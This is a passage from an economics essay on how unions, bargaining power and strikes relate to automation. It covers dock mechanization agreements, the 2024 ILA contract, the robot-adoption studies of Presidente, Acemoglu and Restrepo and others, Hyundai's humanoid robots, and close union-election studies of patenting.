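Before containers, general cargo came in sacks, barrels and crates. Men on the dock piled the goods onto a board or into a sling, a winch lifted the load into the ship, and men in the hold unloaded it and packed each piece by hand. On the West Coast, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) set the minimum gang at four men in the hold, two handling slings, a winch driver, a hatch tender and, in some ports, a boss, with four more men required for loading by hand.

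Union rules created extra work and kept gangs large. They limited the weight of a sling load and could require longshoremen to handle the same cargo twice. In some gangs, half the men rested while the other half worked. The union had won these extra jobs through bargaining, and the jobs raised the employer's costs just as a wage premium would.

In April 1956 Malcom McLean, who owned a trucking company, sent 58 truck-sized metal containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. He wanted to move freight more cheaply and was not responding to a strike. A factory could pack a container, a crane could lift it aboard in a few minutes, and nobody on the dock had to touch the goods. Loading a ship still took crane drivers, but far fewer men in the hold.

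### The West Coast agreement of 1960

In October 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, gave up most of its restrictive rules in return for money and security. Employers could change methods, use labor-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". They could bring machines into the hold and remove an equal number of men, provided four stayed. If the union and employer disagreed about staffing for a new method, the employer could start with its own numbers while the dispute went through the grievance process. The union kept the right to object to unsafe work or an onerous load on any one worker.

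In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund paid for retirement and other benefits, and it guaranteed a minimum weekly income if new methods reduced the available work. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a fall in trade, and it protected only men who were already fully registered. The benefits would shrink if the money ran short.

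The agreement also let employers withhold up to $13,650, about one day's share of the $5 million, for each day of a stoppage that broke its terms. The men who stopped work could therefore lose some of their own retirement money. In terms of the earlier decision rule, employers paid a fixed sum to reduce both the bargained premium and the risk of a stoppage.

This made hand labor cheaper too, which gave employers less reason to mechanize quickly. Productivity rose fast, but much of the early gain seems to have come from heavier loads and smaller gangs, before containers carried much of the coast's cargo. By 1963 the union was pressing employers to mechanize faster because its members were doing more of the lifting.

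Trade grew so much that the income guarantee never had to pay out, and the union gave it up in 1966. Containers then spread, some packing work moved to inland warehouses, and employers began to keep their own crane drivers on staff instead of hiring them through the union's hall. In July 1971 the ILWU began its first coastwide strike since 1948. The strike lasted 134 days in all, interrupted by a federal injunction, and the settlement restored a weekly guarantee. The number of jobs had continued to fall, mostly through retirement.

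On the East Coast, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) won a fee on containers in November 1960, when an arbitration panel ruled that employers must pay for each ton in a container that non-ILA workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. USMX's *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the ILA and the East and Gulf coast employers, reprints the award. The fee was 35 cents a ton on a conventional ship and rose to $1 on a ship largely fitted for containers, so a container holding ten tons could cost an extra $10. The $1 royalty still exists, but inflation has removed about nine-tenths of its value, so it now discourages container use much less. Other royalties were added in 1971 and 1977.

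### Why some unions accept machines

In *Adapt or Resist?*, Parker (2022) argued that a union's response to automation depends on how many occupations it represents. If it represents many, most members do not do the job that the machine would take over, and they may gain if their employer becomes more competitive, whereas the members of a single-occupation union all face the same threat. Parker compared two cases. The industrial unions of the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, cautiously welcomed automation in the 1950s and 1960s, while New York's newspaper typesetters fought it until 1974.

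New York's newspaper typesetters show how effectively a union can delay the adoption of a machine. By the mid-1950s, printers elsewhere in the United States had about 3,000 units for setting type from punched tape, while New York's daily papers had none in operation. The union then allowed the machines on terms that removed most of the savings. A 1961 agreement required papers to train twice as many operators as they needed, in a 70-week course at full pay. By 1962, only papers that also printed editions outside the city had found the machines worth using.

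In 1974 the *Daily News* responded to a union slowdown by having non-union staff set the paper on new machines. The typesetters walked out, the other unions crossed their picket line, and the strike ended after 16 days. The publishers won complete freedom to automate and gave the existing typesetters jobs for life. Ninety-six percent of voters approved the deal.

Ports are not among Parker's cases, and dockworkers appear only in an opening example from Rotterdam. They struck there in January 2016 over automation plans, then accepted the plans that July in return for job guarantees into 2020. The theory does not easily explain the 1960 West Coast agreement, which covered longshoremen and clerks. It predicts that such a fairly narrow group would resist automation, but they made one of the best-known deals to accept machines in American labor history. The typesetters and the Rotterdam dockers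 also stopped resisting once their own jobs were safe. Job guarantees for existing members may therefore matter at least as much as the mix of occupations. Parker's comparison is also a little uneven, because a labor federation can welcome automation in general without accepting any particular machine.

### The 2024 strike and the new contract

On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed ports from Maine to Texas. Fortune (2025) reported that they returned to work after three days with a 62 percent raise over six years, which will take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. The two sides postponed negotiations over automation until January.

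The ILA had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive. According to Lloyd's List (2025), the employers dropped their own automation demands in exchange for new wording on technology. Members ratified the contract in February 2025 with nearly 99 percent in favor, and it runs until September 30, 2030.

The USMX contract bars fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment. It defines "fully automated" narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction", so a machine that a person controls with a screen and joystick does not qualify. The contract separately bars remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large cranes that lift containers on and off ships.

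Terminals may add gantry cranes that stack containers in the yard, and workers may operate them remotely. An ILA member must control a crane's movements when it serves a ship or a truck. When the terminal is handling ships and trucks at once, every crane must have at least one operator. The local parties negotiate staffing for periods when the terminal is serving only a ship. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported that employers had promised an extra job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in use. But the signed contract does not change staffing for existing cranes.

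The staffing rule makes an automated yard crane less valuable to the terminal. One remote operator can often look after several cranes, because each crane does the repetitive movements by itself. If every crane needs its own operator, the terminal saves little labor and is mainly paying for denser stacks. Under the contract, the crane comes closer to complementing labor than replacing it.

The raise pushes in the other direction. By the last year of the contract, a worker on the top rate who works 2,000 hours will cost $48,000 a year more than in 2024, before benefits. That makes replacing the worker more attractive just as the contract makes it harder. (New hires cost much less. They start at $27 or $30 an hour and take four years to reach the top rate.)

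An employer also has to finish bargaining before it buys a machine, whereas the West Coast employers of 1960 could start using one and argue about it afterward. The employer must describe the machine and its effects on each craft in a letter, and certify that it has not bought the equipment yet. Local negotiators then have 120 days. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days, the case must go to arbitration within another 30, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. Unless both sides agree to extend the deadlines, the full process takes about 210 days plus the hearing.

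Settling the staffing first should reduce the hold-up problem, because the employer knows the terms before it buys the equipment. But the terms last only until 2030. Some American ports and operators told GAO that automated cargo equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself. On that timeline, a terminal that buys cranes in 2026 will have to bargain over them again at least once before they pay for themselves.

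### The dispute at Norfolk

The first big test came in Virginia, which planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already had, according to Labor Notes. In August 2025 the ILA sued the state's port authority over automated yard cranes at Norfolk International Terminals (World Port Development, 2026). The union said the authority's operating company had installed the cranes without consulting it, and asked for a permanent injunction.

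Virginia law forbids state agencies to bargain with unions. The operating company exists partly for that reason, and it belongs to the employers' alliance that signed the contract. The port authority argued that it was not itself obliged to recognize the contract. FreightWaves' *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* describes the judge as acknowledging that the company had installed the cranes without consulting the union. The judge may only have been assuming this, because judges normally accept the plaintiff's facts as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

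The judge dismissed the suit in early 2026. *Federal judge dismisses ILA challenge after VIT installs automated gantries* (Miller, 2026), a post on a freight company's blog, reports that the dismissal was procedural and that the union may file again. If the dismissal was procedural, nobody has yet decided whether the cranes broke the contract.

### Whether automated terminals pay

The three terminals that CBS News calls fully automated are all in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Machines there move containers around the yard and stack them, but people still operate the cranes that unload the ships. Fortune (2018) put the cost of automating the TraPac terminal in Los Angeles at more than $1 billion, some of it public money, and the cost of the Long Beach terminal at more than $1.3 billion.

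The two sides disagree about how automation affected jobs. Nacht and Henry (2022), in a study that the employers' association published, found that automation had added work at the two ports. The Pacific Maritime Association (2025) reports that paid hours rose more than twice as much at the automated terminals as at the others between 2015 and 2021. According to SupplyChainBrain, the Economic Roundtable concluded in a study for the ILWU that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs.

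Both could be right, because if an automated terminal attracts more cargo, its total hours can rise even while it uses fewer hours per container. Its rivals may lose that cargo and the work. A better test would track hours per container at each terminal before and after it automated, with similar terminals for comparison. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that growth or decline in trade may affect jobs more than automation does.

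If the union's study is right, the two terminals eliminated about 600 jobs. Spread over 15 years, the $2.3 billion investment comes to about $153 million a year, or roughly $250,000 per job, before interest. West Coast longshore pay and benefits are high enough that this figure is not absurd, but the investment would be a poor one if labor savings were the only return, so the owners must also have expected to handle more cargo.

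One operator told GAO that a ten-year rebuild had doubled its terminal's capacity, reduced its emissions and made it the most productive in the country. But its labor costs rose, partly because it had expanded, and its automated equipment broke down more often than conventional equipment. Two other operators, one American and one foreign, said that after several years their automated equipment was still slower than conventional machines, which they had not expected. Another operator tried remote yard cranes and went back to the old ones.

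These accounts come from interviews, and operators have reasons to defend what they bought. GAO looked for studies published since 2018 and did not find enough to draw broad conclusions. The International Transport Forum, an OECD body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Caltrans, California's transportation department, describes the evidence on productivity as mixed. Automated gates, which read a truck's details with cameras and sensors, have a better record and cost much less.

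### American ports and ports abroad

GAO compared the ten largest American container ports with ten foreign ones in 2023. The table shows how many had at least one terminal using each technology.

| | U.S. ports (of 10) | Foreign ports (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated gates | 10 | 10 |
| Automated yard cranes | 4 | 9 |
| Driverless container vehicles | 1 | 7 |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | 0 | 6 |
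| Automated straddle carriers (which lift, carry and stack) | 1 | 0 |

Unions are part of the reason American ports have not automated more. Some of the people GAO interviewed said American labor agreements made automation harder, and a few operators had not bought automated equipment because they expected resistance or worried about their workers.

But the foreign ports also handle more cargo. GAO chose them from the 21 busiest in its ranking, and one person it interviewed thought a terminal needed to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million standard 20-foot containers a year to have a chance of earning back its investment. Most American ports handle fewer. Foreign ports also move more containers from one ship to another, which is simpler to automate than loading trucks and trains. Singapore gave this as a key reason for automating. Ports in some European countries automated because they were short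 of workers. Because of these differences, the table cannot show how much automation the unions prevented.

### Strikes, contracts and permits

There is no clear case of a strike leading an American terminal to automate. The operators GAO interviewed cited scarce land, denser stacking, safety and California's emissions rules. One said it would not have automated without acquiring the undeveloped land next door. When operators mentioned labor, it was usually as an obstacle to automation. Their answers are only weak evidence against a strike motive, since no operator that deals with a union would want to tell federal auditors it had bought cranes to weaken that union.

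The nearest thing to such a case is the 2002 lockout, when West Coast employers shut out the ILWU for ten days in a dispute partly about technology that would replace clerks' work. The contract that followed let employers introduce it. In 2008 the union accepted employers' right to automate terminals in return for what the Pacific Maritime Association calls "substantial benefits". The conflict helped employers win permission to automate, but the contract did not require them to do so. The first automated cargo equipment reached Los Angeles in 2014, and by 2023 only three of the 12 terminals at the two ports had any, according to the UCLA Labor Center (2023).

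The contractual right to automate has not been enough on its own. The Journal of Commerce (2026) reported in May that union pressure had slowed automation at the two ports "to a snail's pace". Terminals need approval from a public port commission, and the unofficial view at both ports was that a terminal would need the union's support to get it. The union could therefore regain through local politics much of the veto it had given up in bargaining.

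Dock strikes over automation often come after an employer has announced its plans, as in Rotterdam, so they can't be what prompted those plans.

Automating the yard also does not remove the risk of a strike. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen, who control the gates at Los Angeles and Long Beach, were negotiating their own contract. They made up about 2 percent of the ports' workers. Employers estimated that a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The employers reached a deal with the watchmen later that month, The Maritime Executive reported.

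## Factory robots and jobs that pay a premium

American ports have strong unions and fewer automated cranes than ports abroad, but factories seem to show the opposite pattern. In countries where laws and unions give workers more bargaining power, firms have tended to buy more industrial robots, reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble and carry parts. Presidente explains this in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (2022) with hold-up, the same problem that can stop a firm from buying a press.

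### Why sunk costs favor robots

In Presidente's model, a firm pays for its equipment first, then hires a worker and bargains over pay. The wage comes out as:

w = β[p f(k) − rk(1 − σ)]

The output is worth p f(k), and the equipment costs rk. The firm loses a fraction σ of that cost if production never happens, where σ is 0 for equipment it can return at full price and 1 for equipment nobody else wants. The worker's bargaining power is β, also between 0 and 1.

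The formula follows from what each side would lose without a deal. With a deal, the firm ends up with p f(k) − w − rk. Without one, it has no output and still loses σrk, so its gain from the deal is p f(k) − w − rk(1 − σ). The worker gains w, because the model assumes no other income. The two gains add up to p f(k) − rk(1 − σ), and the worker gets a share β of that total.

The press in the earlier example returned $70,000 a year and cost $56,000, and its operators could bargain for 30 percent.

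| Share of the press's cost that is sunk | Amount to divide | Operators get | Firm clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14,000 | $4,200 | $9,800 |
| Half | $42,000 | $12,600 | $1,400 |
| All | $70,000 | $21,000 | −$7,000 |

The operators in the last row get five times as much as those in the first because their refusal to work would cost the firm more, though they are no more skilled or militant.

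Suppose the firm could also buy a robot line that needs no operators, earns the same $70,000 and costs $62,000, leaving a profit of $8,000. The press is the better buy if the firm can recover its whole cost, but once about 11 percent of that cost is sunk, the robots are better, even though they cost $6,000 more. The bargaining power that discourages a firm from buying the press can therefore lead it to buy robots.

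This works only if the robots can run without workers. The model's robot firm has none, unlike a car plant with robots in its welding shop and people on its assembly line. Presidente replies that firms can reprogram, resell or rent out robots, so less of their cost is sunk. He adds that the people who work with them are mostly engineers and specialists, who seldom clash with managers. That is a fair answer for the robots, but the assembly workers could still stop the plant, as the watchmen could at the California ports.

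### Robots and other equipment across countries

Presidente tested the model on robot purchases in 18 industries across 35 OECD countries from 1993 to 2015. He measured sunk costs by the share of each American industry's 1994 equipment spending that went to second-hand equipment, with a smaller share indicating higher sunk costs. Car makers and chemical plants had the highest sunk costs and construction had the lowest, since a builder can sell an excavator much more easily than a car maker can sell a car-body stamping machine. He then left the United States out of the comparison.

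The model predicts that stronger workers will widen the gap in robot purchases between industries like car making and industries like construction, and will widen a gap in the opposite direction for equipment that workers have to run. The table compares an industry whose sunk costs are one standard deviation above average with an average one, and shows how the difference between them changes from the weakest to the strongest level of each kind of protection.

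| Source of bargaining power | Robots bought per year, per thousand workers | Total investment per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Labor rights in the constitution | +0.23 | −23% |
| Strong employee representation | +0.40 | −22% |
| Union coverage | +0.27 | −9% (unclear) |
| Union membership | −0.08 (unclear) | −6% (unclear) |

("Unclear" means statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper gives 26 percent for the first investment figure because it reads a logarithm directly as a percentage.)

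The average industry bought about 0.47 robots per thousand workers a year, so the first three effects on robots are large. The investment column is more persuasive, because total investment falls in the same industries where robot purchases rise. Robots make up a small part of all equipment, so total investment mostly measures capital that complements labor. If a country's car makers were simply richer or more modern, they would presumably buy more robots and more of this other capital.

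Union membership, the most obvious measure of union strength, is the only one that does not predict more robots. It may be a poor guide to bargaining power where contracts also cover workers who never joined a union. In Italy, around 40 percent of workers were members, but contracts covered nearly all workers. Membership does predict more robots when sunk costs are measured differently, which is encouraging but also suggests that the result depends on how those costs are measured.

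A broader comparison of 53 countries from 1995 to 2013 suggests that labor institutions explain up to a third of the differences in robot adoption, about as much as aging populations do. Union membership again explained the least, and by one method almost nothing. The pattern also has clear exceptions. In 2013, French and Japanese car makers both used roughly 100 robots per thousand employees, although union contracts covered almost every worker in France and well under 20 percent in Japan.

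Presidente warns that the evidence "does not necessarily have a causal interpretation", because industry averages don't show which firms bought the robots or how much bargaining power their workers had. A cleaner test would compare firms where workers narrowly voted for a union with firms where they narrowly voted against one.

### A test using strikes

The same paper looks at strikes directly. If firms use robots to protect themselves from stoppages, industries with a history of strikes should buy more robots as prices fall. Few countries have data on robot prices, so Presidente used the price of American computer chips instead. He averaged strikes over the years before 1995, when robots were still uncommon, to avoid counting strikes that robots had caused.

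In OECD countries, when chip prices fell 10 percent, sectors where the number of strikers had been one standard deviation above average bought about 60 more robots a year, equal to 14 percent of average annual purchases. Measuring labor conflict by the number of strikes or total days lost gave similar results, but measuring it by days lost per worker showed no effect.

The exception matters because days lost per worker is the only measure of strikes that doesn't grow with the size of the sector. The test uses the number of robots, not robots per worker, and it covers five very broad sectors, such as manufacturing and mining. A big manufacturing sector has more strikers than a small one, and it also buys more robots whenever they get cheaper, even if strikes have nothing to do with it. The study's controls remove each sector's usual level of purchases, but not a big sector's tendency to add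 more robots. Presidente attributes the exception to poor data, which is possible, but sector size would explain the same results, so they are weak evidence that strikes led to robots.

### Robots where workers have a say

*Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) uses a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. About a quarter of the workplaces had a union, works council or similar body representing employees. Of those, 12 percent used robots, compared with 7 percent of the whole sample.

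Much of that gap comes from size, because big workplaces are more likely to have both robots and representatives. Among workplaces in the same country and industry, those with representatives were 6.9 percentage points more likely to use robots. Adjusting for size, age and other differences reduced this to 1.4 points. That is still a fifth of the average rate of robot use, and it contradicts the simple prediction that hold-up should discourage investment in robots as it does in other machines.

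Belloc and colleagues then examined why workplaces with employee representation used more robots. If managers bought robots to escape conflict, the link should have weakened once the comparison allowed for recent strikes and bad relations, but it didn't. Workplaces where managers reported poor relations were 1.9 percentage points less likely to use robots. The link depended instead on how much say employees had over training, the organization of work and working hours. Representation made no clear difference where employees had little say, but where they influenced working hours, it was associated with about two percentage points more robot use.

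They attribute this to cooperation. Representatives can help retrain people and rearrange shifts, which makes a robot more useful, and workers who have had a say in the plan are less likely to resist it. A later version, *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2022), also reports more training at workplaces with representation, and it finds no evidence of job losses.

The strike test is weaker than it looks. The survey covered only strikes in the previous three years, but a robot in use in 2019 might have been installed ten years earlier. Like other strike counts, the survey also does not measure the power of unions that seldom strike.

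Pay is even harder to rule out because the survey did not record wages. The study instead compared places where employers and unions set wages nationally or by industry with places where each company set its own. Representation was associated with more robots only under centralized bargaining, where local representatives should have less influence over pay. This suggests that higher local pay was not the reason. But a national contract can impose a premium on every plant it covers, so it could encourage plants to adopt robots even if the local works council had no influence on pay.

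The study makes no causal claim. Its attempt to isolate the effect of representation produced an estimate of 15 points, which was ten times the ordinary estimate and only borderline significant. Its findings are compatible with Presidente's, since a wage premium can give a firm a reason to automate and cooperation can make automation easier. In 1960, West Coast dock employers already had a reason to automate and paid $29 million for cooperation.

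### Which jobs firms automate first

A wage premium can give a firm a reason to automate a job even if nobody strikes and the firm has no sunk equipment at risk. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) model jobs that pay workers such premiums, or rents, alongside jobs that don't. When a machine could do two jobs equally well, a firm in the model automates the one with the larger premium.

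The economy as a whole can lose from this. Suppose the firm in the earlier example replaces its $58,000 union worker with the $56,000 machine. The worker moves to a job that pays $50,000 and produces roughly that much there. The economy has then spent $56,000 on a machine to free labor worth $50,000, which wastes $6,000. (The worker loses $8,000 and the firm gains $2,000, which comes to the same thing.)

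If the machine cost $45,000, replacing the worker would benefit the economy too, because the worker could produce $50,000 of output elsewhere. Replacement is wasteful only when the machine costs more than the worker could produce elsewhere but less than the firm has to pay the worker. This waste doesn't occur when high pay reflects a rare skill. A worker who could earn $58,000 anywhere would produce $58,000 in the next job, so a $56,000 machine is a real saving.

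Noble argued that employers knowingly bought inferior machines to control their workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, a machine can be profitable for the firm even if it isn't worthwhile for the economy as a whole, so an employer can have reason to buy it without wanting more control.

The argument depends on premiums being rigid, since a union can save the job by giving up enough of its premium. Giving up the premium is easier for a union that bargains with one plant than for workers under a national contract, and hardest when the premium comes from a licensing law.

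### Premium jobs in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in American wages from 1980 to 2016, when robots took over welding and painting and software took over clerical work. They divided workers into detailed demographic groups and measured each group's exposure to automation. If machines mainly replaced jobs that paid a premium, the best-paid workers in an exposed group should have lost the most. Wage losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within exposed groups.

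That could also happen if machines replaced the most skilled people in each group, so they checked whether exposed workers had moved out of jobs that pay rents. They inferred rents, which can't be observed directly, from pay differences between similar workers in different industries and occupations, the pay people lose when they are laid off, and quit rates. Quit rates help because people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere, whereas someone whose pay only reflects skill could leave without losing much. By every measure, exposed groups had moved toward jobs with lower rents.

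Jobs lost to automation paid, on average, about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives. The loss of these premiums accounts for a fifth of the fall in wages among groups exposed to automation, relative to other groups.

Automation as a whole explains 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980. Of that, 42 percentage points come from lower demand for the workers it replaced, which would have happened even if no jobs had paid a premium. The other 10 come from lost wage premiums.

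The cost savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3 percent over the 36 years, but 60 to 90 percent of that gain disappeared because firms aimed machines at jobs with high premiums, leaving 0.3 to 1.3 percent. These figures depend on a model of the whole economy and on indirect measures of rent, so they are much less certain than the finding that exposed workers lost well-paid jobs. If some of the 35 percent was pay for skill that the measures missed, less of the gain was lost.

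The 35 percent figure includes premiums from several sources besides unions. Some employers pay above the market rate so that workers will stay or try harder, some occupations use licensing to keep competitors out, and some wages stay high by custom. A non-union plant that pays well to keep its workers has the same reason to automate as a plant that pays well because of its union. The American results therefore support the claim that wage premiums encourage automation, but they can't show how many of those premiums came from labor conflict.

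### Raising the minimum wage

A higher minimum wage raises the cost of labor without a shortage or a threat to strike, so researchers can use it to study the effect of that cost alone. In 2016 Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5 percent. Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun (2024), in *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey*, used customs records to test whether manufacturers with more minimum-wage workers in 2015 were more likely to import robots after the increase.

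Overall, they were not. But only 716 of about 466,000 Turkish manufacturers had ever imported a robot, and most of the others were too small to consider it. Like the tomato harvester, a robot costs the same however little it is used.

Larger firms did respond. For each additional percentage point in the share of workers earning the minimum wage, the chance of importing robots rose by 0.4 percent at firms with 50 to 249 employees. At firms with 250 or more, it rose by 2.7 percent according to the paper's abstract and 2 percent according to its text. The increase at large firms built up gradually after 2016 and was stronger where more of the minimum-wage workers did manual or routine jobs, as expected if robots were replacing those workers. Firms in more competitive industries also responded more.

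This could have had only a limited effect on Turkish industry, because the firms best able to buy robots had the least to gain from replacing low-paid workers. At the firms that imported robots, under 5 percent of workers earned the minimum wage, compared with more than 40 percent of all employees. Akgunduz and colleagues also cite two 2021 studies, by Fan and colleagues on China and by Deng and colleagues on Germany, which found that minimum wages encouraged firms to adopt robots.

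Workers can't agree to be paid less than the legal minimum wage, whereas a union can give up part of its members' pay premium. Turkish employers may therefore have had more reason to automate than a unionized employer facing the same rise in pay.

### What robots do to unions and strikes

Robots also affect unions. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Most of these countries had no such figures, so they used a social survey to predict how likely different kinds of people were to belong to a union, and census data to count how many of each kind lived in each region.

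Where a region's exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, union membership fell by about a third of a standard deviation. It fell because employment moved from heavily unionized industries, which tended to use more robots, to less unionized ones. Workers in the industries that bought robots showed no clear tendency to leave their unions.

This could partly explain why union membership performed so badly in Presidente's yearly comparison. If strong unions lead firms to install robots and the robots then reduce membership, a country can end up with many robots and few union members, and the two effects may cancel out in the data. A constitutional right to strike is a safer measure because it doesn't disappear when a factory automates.

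In China, robots seem to have increased labor conflict. Giuntella and Wang (2019), in *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?*, used data from China Labor Bulletin, a Hong Kong labor rights group whose count of strikes and protests rose from 184 in 2011 to 2,664 in 2016. Provinces more exposed to robots had larger increases, mostly in disputes over pay and layoffs. To separate the effect of better robots from that of local booms, they predicted Chinese industries' use of robots from the use of robots in the same industries in Europe.

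The group found most of these disputes on social media, so part of the national rise could reflect better monitoring. That would distort the comparison only if monitoring improved most in the provinces with many robots. The study's explanation is more believable because it also found that wages at mostly state-owned employers fell by 7.7 percent in cities where exposure was one standard deviation higher. These Chinese workers seem to have been defending what they had, whereas Swedish workers whose parishes got electricity had struck for a share of the growing demand for their work.

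### Hyundai's humanoid robots

South Korea has strong unions and many robots. In 2013 its car makers used about 100 robots per thousand employees, among the highest rates in the world, and its electronics makers used almost 80. Hyundai Motor bought most of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2021. It plans to use that company's humanoid robot, Atlas, at its plant in Georgia from 2028.

In June 2026 Hyundai's Korean union voted by 92 percent to authorize a strike. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, reported that the union demanded a veto over the robots. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, thought the union had already accepted that the robots were coming and wanted a deal to limit the harm to workers. Hyundai denied that the robots had anything to do with the dispute and said the union's demands concerned pay and working conditions, according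 to the pseudonymous Russian technology writer Darth Sahara in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (2026).

The workers began partial strikes in July and held their first full-day strike in ten years in August. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) put lost production at 55,200 vehicles and lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won, or about $1.7 billion. Hyundai's own estimate was lower, at more than 1 trillion won, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026).

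Members approved a settlement on August 31 with 62 percent in favor. Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) lists a monthly raise of 100,000 won (about $72), large bonuses, company shares and 500 new technical jobs, but no terms about robots. The union estimated that the package was worth around 40 million won to each of its 39,638 members, or about 1.6 trillion won in total.

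Hyundai said the two sides agreed that robotics and AI were essential to the company's survival, and that they would share information about new projects and respond to changes together. The union seems to have won much less than a veto over robots, but the company's description does not specify what happens if the union objects.

The strikes of 2026 can't have prompted the robot plan, because it was already public. If anything, the plan helped to cause the dispute. But the strikes gave Hyundai another reason to continue with it. In September the company opened a center in Georgia to train Atlas for factory work, and Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, reported that the company intended to use about 25,000 of the robots on Hyundai and Kia lines worldwide over the next few years. The sales lost to the strikes come to about $66,000 per robot. The lost profit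 would be a fraction of that, and Hyundai hoped to make up some of the production, so avoiding one summer like 2026 would probably not pay for the robots.

Starting in Georgia also fits poorly with the idea that Hyundai wants robots mainly to escape its Korean union. An Atlas robot in Georgia doesn't remove any Korean wage premium, and it reduces the cost of a Korean strike only if Hyundai can move production to America. The company may prefer to test new robots at a new plant. But the Korean union has no contract in Georgia, so testing there also lets Hyundai learn what the robots can do before it has to bargain over them at home.

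## American union votes and what employers did next

Like Hyundai, many American companies have plants that a union elsewhere in the company does not cover. When workers at one site form a union, these companies can send the work, or the next investment, somewhere else instead of paying more or buying a machine. The best evidence that they do so comes from American workers' votes on whether to form a union.

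The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, runs union elections. *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure* (Wang and Young, 2024) describes the process. Supporters collect signatures from at least 30 percent of the workers the union would represent, usually at a single workplace, and the board then holds a secret ballot. If a majority votes for the union, the employer has to bargain in good faith but does not have to agree to a contract. Between 56 and 85 percent of winning unions got a first contract in the years the paper covers.

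### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Comparing union firms with non-union firms reveals little about how unions affect investment. Workers may organize because their firm is in decline, or because it is doing well and they want a share, and either condition could change its later investment with or without a union.

Close votes avoid much of this problem. Suppose 200 people vote at each of two factories, and the union gets 102 votes at one and 98 at the other. The factories are probably much alike, and a few absences could have reversed either result, but only one factory now has a union. Across hundreds of such votes, the union probably caused any later difference between the two groups of factories. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

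Bradley, Kim and Tian (2017), in *Do unions affect innovation?*, used 8,809 union elections held between 1980 and 2002, each with at least 100 voters, to compare firms where the union narrowly won with firms where it narrowly lost. Three years after the vote, firms where the union had won applied for 8.7 percent fewer patents. Their patents also received 12.5 percent fewer citations each, which the study treats as a fall in quality. The economists then repeated the test 1,000 times using randomly chosen false thresholds for a union win, where no effect should appear, and the estimates clustered around zero.

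Most of these firms had no patents in a typical year, so the study calculates the percentages on the patent count plus one. For a firm with ten patents, the estimate means roughly one fewer patent.

The fall was statistically clear only in states without right-to-work laws. Such laws forbid contracts that require workers to join or pay a union, which weakens unions. This is what hold-up predicts, because a weaker union can claim less of the return on a sunk investment. (The estimates in right-to-work states were also negative, though, and an unclear result is not the same as no effect.)

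Firms also moved research. By the second year after a union win, a smaller share of the firm's patents came from the state where the vote took place. Moving can't fully explain the decline in patenting, since the study counts a firm's patents wherever its inventors work.

The rest of the explanation is less certain. Inventors who stayed at unionized firms produced fewer patents than those who stayed at the other firms, and top inventors were slightly more likely to leave the unionized firms. Bradley and his co-authors suggest that job security let inventors or their support staff work less hard. But scientists and engineers rarely join private-sector unions, and inventors also produce fewer patents when their laboratory's budget is cut.

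The study found that research spending fell relative to assets at publicly traded firms. Zhang's *Managerial incentives and earnings management* also compared narrow union wins and losses, but found that firms where unions won had inflated their research expenses, apparently to look less profitable before bargaining. The two results are hard to reconcile. The patent counts are safer evidence because they don't depend on company accounts.

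### How random the close votes were

The method assumes that close elections are decided largely by chance, which is not quite true. Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, found that close results tended to favor employers when Republicans controlled the NLRB and unions otherwise. Wang and Young report that workplaces where the union narrowly won and those where it narrowly lost already differed in employment by 13 to 22 percent before the vote.

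Bradley and colleagues found no statistically clear signs of such manipulation, although their estimate was not especially close to zero. They also found that firms on either side of the line had similar patents, size and profits in the election year. This is reassuring, but they could check it only for publicly traded firms.

Unions that barely win are also unusual. When 51 percent voted in favor, the median case took 118 days to close, compared with 11 days when 60 percent did, partly because the parties argued over challenged ballots. More than 12 percent of the narrowest winners faced a vote to remove them within five years, compared with less than 5 percent of unions with more support. A strong union could therefore affect patents quite differently, and this method can't measure that effect.

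### When the work can move

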